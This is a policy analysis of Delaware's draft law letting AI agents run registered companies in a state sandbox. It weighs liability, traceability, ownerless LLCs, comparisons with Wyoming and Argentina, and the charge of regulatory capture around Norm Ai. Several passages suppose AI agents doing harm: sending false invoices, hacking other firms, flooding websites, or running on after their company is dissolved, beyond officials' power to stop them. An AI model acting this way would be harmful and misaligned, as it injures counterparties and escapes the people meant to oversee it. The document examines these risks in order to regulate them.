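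### The supporters' reply

Supporters argue that software already does business on its own, that existing law may let it run a company, and that a ban would fail. They say it would be better to give the software a registered company that injured people can find. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez call this wrapping AI "in legal form" and say it makes an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable".

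At a June 2026 meeting, Callahan said that AI agents already make transactions, citing Morgan Stanley, which he said is giving them access to stock trading platforms, Spotlight Delaware reported. He added that no clear party is held accountable when things go wrong. The example supports his first point but not his second, because someone who lost money on a trade through a large bank would know the bank's name, and regulators could examine its records. The bank and its customer might blame each other, but both could be easily identified.

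If an agent acts online under a name nobody can connect to a person, its victim may have a good legal claim but nobody to sue. Werbach writes that to deal with agents, the law needs ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and establish who authorized it. Where the risks are large, there must also be money to pay claims. The case for the AIC depends on how much of this it would add to what an ordinary company provides.

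### Whether software can already run a company

The claim that existing law may allow AI-run companies comes largely from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. In a 2014 article he described how an LLC could end up under a program's control with no human members at all. Suppose a programmer has written software that rents out computer storage:

1. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member.
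2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company's internal affairs, which commits the LLC to do whatever the software decides.
3. She transfers money and the storage business to the LLC.
4. She resigns as a member and names no successor.

If the LLC still exists after the last step, it can own property, make contracts and sue, but it has no owner and only the software determines what it does. The software doesn't need to become a legal person, because the LLC already is one and its operating agreement ties its conduct to the software's decisions.

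LLC laws normally dissolve a company that has no members. The uniform act does so after 90 days, but it also lets operating agreements override most of its rules. Bayern argued that a founder could remove this rule because it is not on the act's list of exceptions. Delaware's LLC Act allows 90 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides (§ 18-801), and a founder might try to specify a thousand years. A variation on the scheme uses two LLCs. The programmer makes each the sole member of the other and then leaves both, so each has a member but no human owns either.

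Nay and Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, drew on this argument in their 2023 *Science* essay, "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law". They wrote that the legal system may be more prepared for AI agents than many people believe. They argued that giving agents a legal form would restrain them better than trying to ban powerful AI, partly because it would establish whom to sue. The *Fortune* article applies the same reasoning to Delaware.

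Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected Bayern's reading in a 2018 article and argued that LLC statutes do not give software a route to legal personhood. The wording of Delaware's act partly supports him. The act allows a period after the last member leaves so that someone, such as a dead owner's estate, can bring in a new member. A judge could well decide that a thousand-year period does not serve that purpose. The two-LLC version fits the wording better, but a court might still treat it as a sham. No court appears to have ruled on either version. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez can therefore safely write that nothing "clearly prevents" an AI agent from operating a company, but that is a weaker claim than saying the law allows it.

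Patibanda-Sanchez was more doubtful in 2025, when she said that Delaware's rules probably prevent an AI agent from starting an LLC. This doesn't quite contradict the later article, because starting a company is different from running one, and Bayern's programmer starts the company herself. If software can already run an LLC, the AIC's supporters must justify its extra protection by something other than the need to make the practice legal. If software can't, Delaware would be creating the practice it says it wants to control.

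Their best response is to point to what owners can do in practice. No statute prevents the human owner of an LLC from approving whatever the software recommends without reading it, so an AI agent can effectively run the company. This arrangement doesn't require anything as ingenious as Bayern's method, which makes it the most useful baseline for judging the AIC.

### The danger of companies with no owner

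Lynn LoPucki, whose more recent work attacks limited liability itself, accepted Bayern's legal argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he predicted that companies under a program's control would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is the greatest advantage. He also warned that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can escape one state's rules by moving to another, and states that compete for registrations have little reason to be strict.

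An ownerless company run by a program could hide criminals better than a shell company with a hired director, because a program can't be frightened into talking to the police as a director can. This weakens the reply that an ownerless company adds little because criminals can already hide behind such shell companies.

The draft bill guards against ownerless companies better than the LLC Act does. An AIC dissolves when it has no member (§ 81-601(a)(3)), and its operating agreement can't change that rule (§ 81-205(d)(8)). Because one AIC can't be the member of another, two AICs can't own each other. But an AIC might still be able to own the LLC that owns it, since an LLC can be an AIC's member and the draft doesn't forbid an AIC to own an LLC. The Sandbox Committee would presumably reject such a plan, but a permanent law without a committee would need to require a human at the end of the chain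 of ownership.

The draft also leaves the LLC Act unchanged, so anyone who trusted Bayern's argument could still try to create an ownerless LLC after the bill passed. If supporters regard that as a real danger, the General Assembly could address it by adding a sentence to the LLC Act, without creating a new kind of company or a new liability shield.

LoPucki's point about competition between states also weakens the warning that AI businesses will move offshore. Any government can use that warning to justify looser rules, and Argentina is already competing for the same businesses.

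### Wyoming and Argentina

Several states have laws recognizing businesses that people govern through blockchain software, but Delaware's plan is unusual in letting an AI agent be the manager, as Quinn notes. The best-known of these laws, which Wyoming passed in 2021, covers decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). Members of a DAO typically hold digital tokens and vote on proposals. Programs stored on a blockchain, called smart contracts, then carry out the decisions automatically.

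Wyoming treats a DAO as a type of LLC, so its members have limited liability. The DAO must publicly identify the smart contracts that run it, and those contracts must be updatable. Outsiders can therefore often inspect the code itself, which the AIC draft does not provide for. Disclosing code suits smart contracts better than AI agents, because a smart contract usually follows fixed rules that an expert can read, whereas reading an AI model's code would reveal little about what it will do next.

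Argentina's bill goes further by making human shareholders optional. According to The Next Web, its most autonomous type of company, modelled on a DAO, would still need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply.

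If the promoter's liability covers only obligations that exist at formation, it may not help someone whom the company injures two years later, even though it sounds stricter than anything in Delaware's draft. Directors' liability could matter more to that person, since legal commentary on the bill indicates that a director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain answerable for what it does.

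The bill, which would replace a 1972 companies law, has moved slowly. The Argentine Senate began work on it in June 2026 (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*). The minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, defended it before a committee that month, and it met objections over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). It then stalled, and was still in committee on August 11, when the governing party revived the debate (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

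| | Who owns it | Who pays for harm | Capital required | Who can shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware LLC using an AI agent | One or more members | The LLC, and in exceptional cases its owner | None | Its members or the Court of Chancery |
| Wyoming DAO | Its members, usually token holders | The DAO; its members have limited liability | None | Its members, a court, or the Secretary of State if it no longer has a lawful purpose |
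| Argentina's proposed non-human corporation | Shareholders are optional | The company, plus a human promoter for obligations at formation | No special minimum reported | Unclear; state control is one of the disputed points |
| Delaware AIC | One member | The AIC, and its member in some cases | An amount set by the Secretary of State | Its member, the Secretary of State or the Court of Chancery |

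The debate in Argentina has been much like Delaware's. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human creates the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. President Javier Milei responded that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named structure to refer to.

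Suleyman's objection doesn't apply to Delaware's draft, which gives legal standing to the company rather than the AI agent. Harari's objection applies at least in part, because the draft doesn't make any particular human answerable for what the company does.

### What registration would add

An AIC would be easier to identify than an ordinary Delaware LLC. Its certificate of formation must name its member, whereas an LLC's doesn't have to name its owners. Its name must also include "AIC" or "Artificial Intelligence Company" (§ 81-106), so a supplier would know it was dealing with an AIC even without the required disclosures.

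The AIC would also be easier to sue. It needs a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware, and that agent must already serve more than 50 entities that aren't AICs (§ 81-109). This should keep out agents that exist only to make one company hard to reach. If a victim's lawyer can't deliver the papers to the agent, the Secretary of State can accept them instead (§ 81-701).

But public records may not identify the people behind an AIC. If its member is an LLC, the LLC's own certificate need not name them. Officials could ask about them in the AIC's application, but § 8011 would keep that information from the public. In March 2025 the US Treasury also dropped a requirement for American companies to report their real owners to the federal government. Each AIC must give its registered agent the contact details of a human "member representative" (§ 81-108), but the draft doesn't require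 the certificate to name that person, nor does it make them liable for the AIC's debts. Requiring the AIC's certificate to name the humans who ultimately control it would solve most of this problem.

Another problem is that the register can show who owns an AIC, but not which AIC caused a particular harm. Counterparties would receive the registration number before they dealt with the company, but strangers wouldn't. If an AI agent sent so many requests to a small firm's website that the site collapsed, the firm would have to connect those requests to a company before it could look up the owner. Werbach's proposal comes closer to solving this, because its most basic tier would assign a unique identifier to the agent itself.

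The activity records would help once the victim had found the right company. An AIC would have to document every action its software takes, which an ordinary LLC doesn't have to do. The proposed exemption from public records law covers the copies that officials hold, so someone who sued the AIC could still demand the company's own copies through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. A signed list of actions might not explain why the agent took them, but it could show that the agent sent a false invoice and when, which is often what a victim most needs to prove.

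The AIC also has a capital requirement, so it does better on Werbach's list than an LLC that leaves its decisions to the same software. This is the strongest part of the supporters' reply, and it answers Comer, but only for companies that become AICs.

### Whether the state could stop an AIC

Delaware would have much more power over an AIC than it has over an LLC. To close an LLC for misusing its powers, the Attorney General must persuade the Court of Chancery to cancel the LLC's certificate. Under § 8009(e), the Secretary of State could suspend an AIC's owner from the sandbox immediately and order the AIC dissolved, without going to court. She would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the owner had broken the rules or was about to. The grounds include crimes, deceptive trade practices, business outside the approved plan and anything "harmful to the interests of this State or its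 residents".

The owner could appeal to the Sandbox Committee, but the draft rules out a further appeal to a court. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez understate the officials' power when they write that officials could "ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve" an AIC.

The Secretary of State, the Attorney General or any creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for cause, including unlawful activity or too little capital (§ 81-601(a)(4)). The creditor's right is unusual, because under the LLC Act normally only a member or manager can ask for a company's dissolution. A supplier who discovered that an AIC was running out of money could go to court before the money was gone, and the judge could choose a milder remedy than closing the company.

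The emergency power applies when the "sandbox participant", meaning the owner, has done something wrong. If the AI agent commits a crime that the owner knew nothing about, the owner could argue that the power doesn't apply because it did nothing wrong itself. Officials would probably reject that argument, because the listed grounds include activity outside the AIC's purpose. The Attorney General could go to the Court of Chancery in any case. Adding "or the AIC" to the clause would remove the ambiguity.

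A more basic limit is that dissolving a company does not switch off its software. In Wyoming, for example, the Secretary of State can dissolve a DAO, but its smart contracts keep running on the blockchain. The AIC draft partly addresses this in the application, where the applicant must describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorized activity and swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the AI agent. But officials cannot shut the agent down themselves and depend on the owner to do it. A dissolved AIC may also keep operating for a reasonable time to get the best price for its assets (§ 81-602(d)).

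Officials also have to find out that something is wrong. The draft requires owners to report adverse events promptly, under rules the committee has yet to write, and counterparties learn where to complain. That could work well for a slow problem, such as a series of unpaid refunds. But an agent that breaks into another company's computers could do most of the damage before anyone in Delaware reads a report.

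### Careless operators could stay outside

These safeguards apply only to firms that choose them. Under § 8005(a), an applicant "may apply" to join the sandbox, and no clause requires a company run by an AI agent to become an AIC.

Two hypothetical new firms want AI agents to book freight. The first has $2 million, has tested its agent thoroughly and already keeps good records. It could become an AIC at little extra cost, and its owner would gain the draft's extra protection against agency claims. People it injures would gain a guaranteed minimum of capital to claim against, but lose one way to hold its owner liable. The second firm has $5,000 and has hardly tested its agent. It would struggle to win approval as an AIC, so it forms an LLC, and its owner approves whatever the agent suggests. People it injures are no better off than they are today.

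Delaware would therefore add most of its supervision where it was least needed. This seriously weakens the traceability argument, which relies heavily on concern about software that nobody can trace. The people who run such software are the least likely to fill in an application that asks about their criminal convictions.

Supporters have some good replies. Limited liability has always been a reward for registering a company, and Werbach also relies on legal protection to persuade people to register agents voluntarily. Large customers and insurers might come to insist on dealing with AICs, which would put pressure on firms that hadn't become AICs. And a small test like the sandbox can't be expected to fix every AI-run business in the country. That last reply is fair, but it also means that supporters can't present the AIC as a solution to anonymous software.

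### Banning AI-run companies, or leaving them unrecognized

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez dismiss prohibition as unlikely to succeed, and they are probably right that no state could stop people from using AI agents in business. But Delaware could refuse to register companies that have no human in charge, which would be far easier to enforce because the state controls its own register. It could require every LLC to name a human responsible for supervising its software. Some owners would name someone who did nothing, but a victim might at least be able to sue that person for negligence.

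Delaware could also leave the law alone. Anyone who ran an AI business without forming a company would then be personally liable for its debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of a blockchain lending service sued after a thief stole about $55 million from it. The DAO behind the service had never registered as a company. A federal judge in California allowed the users to pursue investors who held its voting tokens, on the theory that these investors were partners who could each owe the whole loss. The lack of a legal form can therefore help victims who can identify the people behind a business.

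Under this approach, victims may not be able to identify who is responsible, or may find an operator in a country whose courts won't help. An AIC law wouldn't reach those operators either, because they would have no reason to apply. The offshore argument is more convincing for respectable firms that would prefer to form an American company but would form an Argentine one if they had to. But a firm that wants American customers usually needs American bank accounts and suppliers, and a court can often seize money or property in the United States.

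Comer could instead ask Delaware to make the safeguards compulsory, with no extra protection for owners. Any company registered in the state and run by an AI agent would have to name its human owners, keep records and hold capital. Careless operators who used a Delaware company would then have to comply too. It would be hard to decide when an AI agent "runs" a company, because an owner could avoid the rule by paying someone to approve the agent's decisions without reviewing them. A test based on how much the human actually reviews would be harder to evade but also harder to enforce.

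## Whether the test would favour well-connected AI firms over competitors

Comer alleges regulatory capture, meaning that companies with government connections may have written the rules. He also says Delaware could lock out competitors, meaning that those companies' rivals may be unable to get into the test. He hasn't clearly claimed that AICs in the test could undercut ordinary businesses, though that is a natural worry about any program that excuses some businesses from rules their rivals must follow.

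### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies may each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they work hard to get it, while the cost is spread across millions of people who barely notice. Control over the entry of new rivals is one of the most valuable things a government can give an industry.

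Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads. Limits were stricter where railways carried goods over short distances and so faced more competition from trucks.

Influence alone doesn't prove capture, since officials can take good advice from people with something to gain. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They said a critic should show that a policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately worked to move it. By that standard, a meeting between a company and an official is weak evidence of capture.

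### What Norm Ai stands to gain

Norm Ai, which leads the state's private partners, sells AI compliance software, as The Next Web noted. Its systems turn laws and company policies into automated checks, such as reviews of an investment firm's advertisements. The Innovation Attorney puts its valuation at $1.2 billion in June 2026. Its investors include Vanguard, Citi, the technology investor Coatue, and Blackstone, which announced a $50 million investment in November 2025.

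Norm Ai, the firm that leads the partnership, does have wealthy investors. But the liability shield covers only an AIC's owner, so it would help them directly only if Norm Ai owned an AIC. The draft doesn't stop Norm Ai from applying through a Delaware company.

Norm Ai is more likely to benefit by gaining customers. An AIC's manager must document every action in a signed record, and an applicant must show that it can monitor its AI agent and shut it down. The Innovation Attorney describes a Norm Ai product that checks each of an agent's actions against the limits of its authority and could produce such a record.

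If, hypothetically, 50 AICs each paid $40,000 a year for compliance software, they would spend $2 million a year in total, which is very little for Norm Ai, a company worth $1.2 billion. If a permanent law led to 10,000 AICs, they would spend $400 million a year at the same price. Norm Ai is therefore probably most interested in what happens after the test, and in whether its way of supervising agents becomes the standard.

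The draft does not require an AIC to buy from Norm Ai or any other named supplier. A competitor could sell the same kind of software, and a capable owner could build its own. Norm Ai would still have a head start because it has discussed the framework with the official who would run the program.

### Who drafted what

Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, works at the Wilmington law firm Richards Layton and Finger, according to Spotlight Delaware. A committee of the state bar association proposes changes to Delaware's corporation statute in most years, so it isn't unusual for a private lawyer to draft a bill there. The draft's footer includes the letters "DLS", which probably stand for the Division of Legislative Services, the General Assembly's drafting staff. If so, public employees had also worked on the text by June 2.

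Norm Ai has published a narrower claim about its role than some accounts suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that a partnership led by Norm Ai is developing "the framework for industry engagement with AICs". That could mean recruiting companies for the test or working out the terms for taking part, but it doesn't obviously mean writing the bill. The article doesn't explain how the state chose Norm Ai, whether anyone is paying it, or whether other companies could compete for the role.

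The Innovation Attorney goes further and describes the statute as "drafted alongside Norm Ai after its $1.2 billion valuation in June 2026". This is doubtful because the surviving draft is dated June 2, so almost all the work on it must have come before any valuation that month. Norm Ai may still have contributed, but this account is weak evidence that it did.

It is also uncertain where the idea came from. Spotlight Delaware reported in June that it was unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the plan. The state's July 2025 announcement described a sandbox that would also cover biotechnology, healthcare, chemicals and financial services (Delaware News, 2025), so an AI-run company was only one of many things it could have produced. Nay could have influenced the choice, but officials could equally have chosen company law because Delaware is known for it.

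At the end of the *Fortune* article, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez invite companies building AI agents to develop the framework "with us". This is the nearest thing to a public answer to the capture charge, and it suggests that Norm Ai doesn't expect to be the only company consulted. But the invitation is addressed to the industry, not to suppliers, insurers or lawyers for injured people, who might want different rules.

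Parts of the draft are evidence against capture by AI developers or owners of AICs. An AI company would be unlikely to ask for a duty on owners to add capital, a presumption that the AIC knows whatever its agent could work out, or a power for one official to close the business without going to court. These clauses are weaker evidence against capture by Norm Ai, because it sells compliance software and can profit from strict rules.

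The evidence for Comer's first claim therefore shows that Norm Ai had unusual access to the state, but not yet that it used that access to change a particular rule.

### The committee that would choose

The Sandbox Committee would have ten voting members under § 8002 of the Delaware House of Representatives draft.

| Voting member | Votes | How the person gets the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of State, who chairs the committee | 1 | By office; the Governor appoints the Secretary with the Senate's consent |
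| Attorney General | 1 | By office; voters elect the Attorney General |
| Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court | 1 | By office; a governor appoints the Chief Justice with the Senate's consent |
| Chair of the AI Commission | 1 | By office |
| Lawyers licensed in Delaware | 2 | The Governor appoints them |
| People with experience of developing or using AI | 2 | The Governor appoints them |
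| Other individuals | 2 | The Secretary of State appoints them |

Approving an applicant would take six votes. The Secretary of State and the six appointees would hold seven, so they could admit a company even if the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission all objected. The Governor and the Secretary could each remove their own appointees at any time. Four legislators, one from each party's caucus in each house, would sit on the committee without a vote.

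The Secretary of State would have far more influence than her single vote gives her. As Sandbox Administrator, she would review each application and recommend a decision. She would set the minimum capital amount and could issue emergency rules that last 60 days without the committee's approval. Section 8005(b)(3) also lets her or the committee add "any other requirement" for applicants.

That last power creates the clearest opening for capture. The Secretary could require every applicant to use a monitoring system with features that only Norm Ai offered. There is no sign that Patibanda-Sanchez plans to do so, and she could have good reasons to set technical standards. But the draft doesn't require her to consult anyone first, or to check that more than one supplier could meet the standard. Letting only the full committee use this power would be a simple improvement.

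*AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported in September that a new political group linked to the AI industry had paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for attorney general, another office with a vote. This is weak evidence of an attempt to influence the sandbox, because an attorney general makes many other decisions that matter to AI companies. The Attorney General's department also has not behaved as though the industry controls it. According to Baker, it subpoenaed OpenAI a year after approving the company's for-profit restructuring.

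### Conflicts of interest

The draft has no conflict-of-interest clause for the committee. Delaware's general code of conduct for state officials, in chapter 58 of Title 29, would probably cover some conflicts. It bars officials from reviewing a matter in which they have a personal or private interest, and it applies to unpaid members of state committees as well as employees. An AI engineer on the committee who earned a salary from an applicant would have to stay out of the decision on that application.

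The code deals mainly with money and family ties, so it fits the worry about Norm Ai less well. Developing a policy with a company doesn't give an official a financial stake in that company, so Patibanda-Sanchez could probably vote on an application from Norm Ai or one of its customers. The code also directs officials to avoid conduct that would make the public suspect a breach of trust. She could ask the state's Public Integrity Commission for advice or send a designee, though someone from her own department might not seem much more independent.

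The code's requirements for a member who works for an applicant's rival are less clear. Refusing a strong competitor could help the member's employer, but it might help every other company in the field equally, and the code's test is whether the effect on the employer differs from the effect on similar businesses. This matters because the draft reserves two seats for people with AI experience, and many of the best candidates will work at AI companies.

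The code of conduct for judges requires them to step aside when people could reasonably question their impartiality. If a dispute about an AIC reached the Delaware Supreme Court, a Chief Justice who had voted to admit that company would probably have to leave the case to colleagues.

The General Assembly could deal with most of this by requiring members to disclose any recent work with an applicant, its suppliers or its competitors, and to step aside if that work was substantial. It would be harder to decide whether joint work on the framework itself should count. The rule would have to include such work to cover the relationship that prompted the complaint, but the Secretary of State might then have to step aside often.

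### Whether rivals could get in

Comer's second claim has less support in the text. The draft names no favoured company and sets no limit on the number of participants, so admitting one company does not require refusing another. If ten companies apply to test AI-run bookkeeping, the committee can admit all ten.

The test in section 8006(e) is whether an applicant understands its innovation and has a good enough plan to test, monitor and end it while protecting counterparties. Passing that test doesn't entitle an applicant to a place under the draft, and the committee doesn't have to give reasons for a refusal. The committee could therefore accept one of two equally good applications and refuse the other.

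Neither a refused applicant nor a competitor of an admitted company could appeal. Section 8006(h) rules out review of decisions to grant or refuse an application under the Administrative Procedures Act, Delaware's general law on how state agencies make decisions, and makes those decisions not "otherwise appealable". Someone with proof of deliberate discrimination could still bring a federal constitutional claim, because a state statute can't take that right away. But courts usually uphold decisions about business regulation if they can find any rational basis for them, so few applicants would win.

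The decision would at least come quickly. The Secretary has ten business days to review an application, consult the relevant agencies and make a recommendation. The committee must decide within 30 calendar days of the filing, though it can take up to 30 more, or agree a longer extension with the applicant. Speed helps small companies that can't wait long. It could also help companies that officials already know, because ten business days is little time to understand an unfamiliar AI system.

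Connected firms may gain more from timing than from the outright exclusion of rivals. Only companies that register in the sandbox's first six months could count on a full 24-month test, and the Secretary could open the sandbox early by publishing a notice. Suppose one company knows the opening date in advance and registers in the second month, while a rival learns of the sandbox from the news and registers in the tenth. The first can test for 24 months, but the second has only 20 before the sandbox closes. Releasing the date and the application form several months ahead would remove most of that advantage.

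### What entry would cost

The capital requirement may be the largest barrier, though its size depends on the minimum the Secretary of State sets. The applicant needs adequate capital as well as the AIC, so a small company might have to find money for both.

The application fee is also unknown. It must roughly reflect the cost of running the sandbox, so it could be high if few companies apply. If the program cost $600,000 to run, a fee of $3,000 would cover it with 200 applicants, but with 20 applicants the fee would have to be $30,000. Each new innovation needs a separate application. A $30,000 fee would hardly matter to a large AI company, but it might matter to a two-person start-up. The draft doesn't mention a lower fee for small firms.

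The $1,000 annual tax is too small to keep out a serious applicant. Delaware has long charged an LLC $300 a year, so an AI-run company would pay about $1,400 more over a two-year test.

The draft's one clear protection for existing businesses is its rule on registered agents, but this protects established agents, not the AI firms that Comer's argument is about. An AIC's registered agent must already serve more than 50 entities that aren't AICs (§ 81-109), so a new agent could not start out by specializing in AICs. An AI company would only have to hire an established agent, which typically charges between $50 and a few hundred dollars a year.

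Under Delaware's corporation law, a registered agent that serves more than 50 entities already counts as commercial and has extra duties. The drafters seem to have borrowed that threshold, rather than chosen it to favour particular firms, and made it a condition of entry. They could have kept the duties, which help people who want to sue, without excluding new agents.

A company refused entry to the test might not be harmed much, because it could still let an AI agent make its decisions inside an ordinary LLC. It would go without the added protection against agency claims and any exemptions from state rules. The harm would therefore depend largely on which exemptions its rivals received.

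### Exemptions and ordinary competitors

The committee can grant some or all of the exemptions from state rules that a participant requests, but it can't offer any others (§ 8006(g)), so two AICs in the same business could operate under different rules because one had better lawyers. An experienced firm would know which rules to list, while a newcomer might discover only after approval that it had left out a costly one.

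Businesses outside the sandbox would have a bigger disadvantage. Suppose a state rule requires a qualified person to sign every safety report on a commercial building, at a cost of $200 per report. An exempt AIC that produces 5,000 reports a year would save $1 million annually. A human-run inspection firm competing for the same customers couldn't apply for the exemption, because the sandbox is open only to companies testing an AI manager. The firm could lose business even if its reports were better.

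The draft supports this third version of the competition objection more clearly than it supports the claim about locked-out rivals. In *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020), Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell argued that a sandbox can help new products reach the market, but can also create a privileged class of companies when competitors don't get the same relief. The AIC's liability shield could add to that advantage if it lowered an owner's expected costs.

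As a check on the committee, the draft lets it waive a rule only if the agency responsible for that rule agrees (§ 8006(d)(4)). In the example, the body that oversees building inspections could insist on a human signature. Federal rules would still apply, since a Delaware committee can't waive them.

But that check could also help insiders, because a licensing body may be close to the people it licenses. Stigler used occupational licensing as one of his main examples of regulation that limits competition. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court dealt with a board, made up mostly of practising dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. A similar board in Delaware could block an AIC just to protect its members' income. In that case, the well-connected firms would be existing ones shutting out the AI company.

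Other limits reduce the damage an exemption could do to ordinary firms. AICs could deal only with businesses and other entities during the test, so shops and services that sell to individuals would be largely unaffected. Every exemption would also end with the participant's test, so a competitor might survive two years of unfair prices, although a small firm with thin profits might not.

Delaware could reduce the problem by offering the same exemption to any company that met the same safety conditions, whether a person or an AI agent ran it. That would usefully make some exemptions harder to justify. If officials thought it too risky to excuse every inspection firm from the signature rule, they would have to explain why it was safe to excuse an AIC. They might sometimes have a good reason, such as closer monitoring or more capital.

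### What the public could find out

The draft exempts companies' records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act (§ 8011) and requires committee members to keep the records they receive confidential (§ 8002(h)). The four legislators on the committee could read an application that troubled them but could not describe its contents to their colleagues. Officials may share records with other state agencies, federal agencies, foreign regulators, grand juries and the State Auditor or Inspector General, but the list doesn't mention legislatures.

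The draft also exempts the Sandbox Committee's rules and decisions from the Administrative Procedures Act (§ 8004). Delaware agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and let people comment on it. The committee could adopt a rule without doing either, and nobody could challenge the rule under that act. A company excluded by a new requirement might not have had a chance to object to it.

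Some information would still reach the public:

| Information | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|
| An admitted AIC's name, owner and stated business | Yes, in its certificate of formation (§ 81-201) |
| Applications, test data and reports of accidents | No, unless they come out in a court case or another permitted disclosure |
| The exemptions a company received | Probably on request, because the committee lists them in its own order |
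| The names of refused applicants | Possibly, if the committee discusses them in an open meeting |
| The number of applicants | Only if the committee chooses to publish it |
| The committee's overall findings | Yes, up to six months after the last test ends (§ 8013) |

The entry on exemptions depends on an interpretation of Section 8011, which covers company records that officials receive. An order approving an application is the committee's own document, so a court would probably treat it as a public record, though officials might remove confidential details. The draft doesn't require anyone to publish these orders, so a competitor would have to know to ask for them.

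Delaware's open-meetings law would help a little, because the draft exempts records but not meetings. The law generally requires public bodies to vote in public and record how each member voted. But it also allows them to discuss confidential documents in private, so a reporter might see six people vote for a company without hearing their reasons.

Suppose two firms apply to run AI freight companies, and the committee admits only the one that uses Norm Ai's software. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the other firm was refused because it had a poor plan for stopping its agent or because the committee favoured a partner's customer. The refused firm could publish its own application, but it couldn't show that the other one was worse.

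Secrecy would therefore hurt honest officials as well as the public. A member who had rejected the second firm for good reasons would have to keep the records supporting that decision confidential. A participating company cleared by an investigation also could not tell the general public about the result unless a law required it to (§ 8011(d)).

There is a good case for some confidentiality. Applicants would have to explain how their agents work, who their customers are and how they would stop an agent in an emergency. Rivals could copy some of this, and criminals could use it to attack the system. Participants might also report mistakes more fully if they didn't expect them to be made public, and those reports are much of what Delaware hopes to get from the test.

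That case doesn't support an exemption as broad as § 8011, because Delaware's public-records law already protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The new exemption matters mainly for records that don't qualify for that protection. The committee could publish a short notice of every decision, with the applicant's name, the votes, the exemptions and a paragraph of reasons, without revealing how anyone's AI agent works. It could let refused applicants choose whether to be named, since a firm might not want its rejection made public.

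The exemption in § 8011 covers records that officials obtain in running the sandbox, so it would not shield emails about drafting the bill, even after enactment. Other exceptions might apply to some of those emails.

### Evidence from earlier sandboxes

The best evidence on what admission is worth comes from the United Kingdom, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a sandbox for financial products in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche, compares how much money companies raised before and after they entered with how much similar companies that had not entered raised. Companies raised about 15% more after joining, and their probability of raising any money rose by about 50%.

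A simple comparison could mislead, because the FCA chose companies that it thought promising and investors might have backed them anyway. Cornelli and his co-authors dealt with this partly by comparing companies in the early groups with companies that entered later, and found similar results. The FCA had judged both kinds good enough to admit, so its selection is less likely to explain a difference between them. Companies also choose when to apply, however, so the comparison could not rule out every difference between the groups.

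The result gives Comer's objection some support, because if investors treat admission as a sign of quality, a committee that favoured its friends would help them raise money as well as giving them a place in the test. AICs would have to tell counterparties that the state doesn't endorse them, but investors could still see admission that way. The study also can't show how much of the extra money was new investment and how much would otherwise have gone to competitors.

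The UK result partly counts against Comer, because the effect was stronger for smaller and younger companies, which investors usually know least about. A fair sandbox could therefore help newcomers catch up with established firms. The UK evidence makes fair admission more important, but it doesn't suggest that sandboxes usually protect powerful firms.

There is much less evidence on who gets in. The FCA reported in its *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017) that it accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first year. Most were start-ups, though the first group also included the large banks HSBC and Lloyds. The 34% acceptance rate shows that the FCA was selective, not that it was unfair. To test for favouritism, a researcher would need to check whether applicants with connections were accepted more often than others of similar quality. Outsiders can't do this because the FCA names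 only the companies it accepts.

Some American sandboxes have attracted few applicants. Arizona opened the first state sandbox for financial technology in 2018 and admitted only about ten companies in its first two years. If Delaware attracted equally few applicants, the committee would have little reason to turn good ones away, and might admit weak ones so that it had something to report. The few companies admitted would still have an advantage, because they would supply most of the evidence for a permanent law.

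These comparisons can show that a place in a sandbox can be valuable, but not how Delaware's committee would choose. The FCA, a financial regulator, published its admission criteria and had long experience of supervising the businesses it admitted. The Governor and Secretary of State would choose most of Delaware's committee, which would test a new kind of company instead of new financial products. Delaware could make its program much easier to study by keeping comparable records of accepted and refused applicants and letting independent researchers examine them in confidence.

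## What Congress could do about it

Comer's letter to Governor Meyer is a request, and Meyer could legally ignore it. To compel an answer, Comer would need a subpoena, which the Oversight Committee's rules let him issue on his own authority. If Meyer still refused, the committee and then the full House could vote to hold him in contempt. The House could then ask a federal court to order him to comply, or refer him to the Justice Department for prosecution, which could lead to up to a year in jail.

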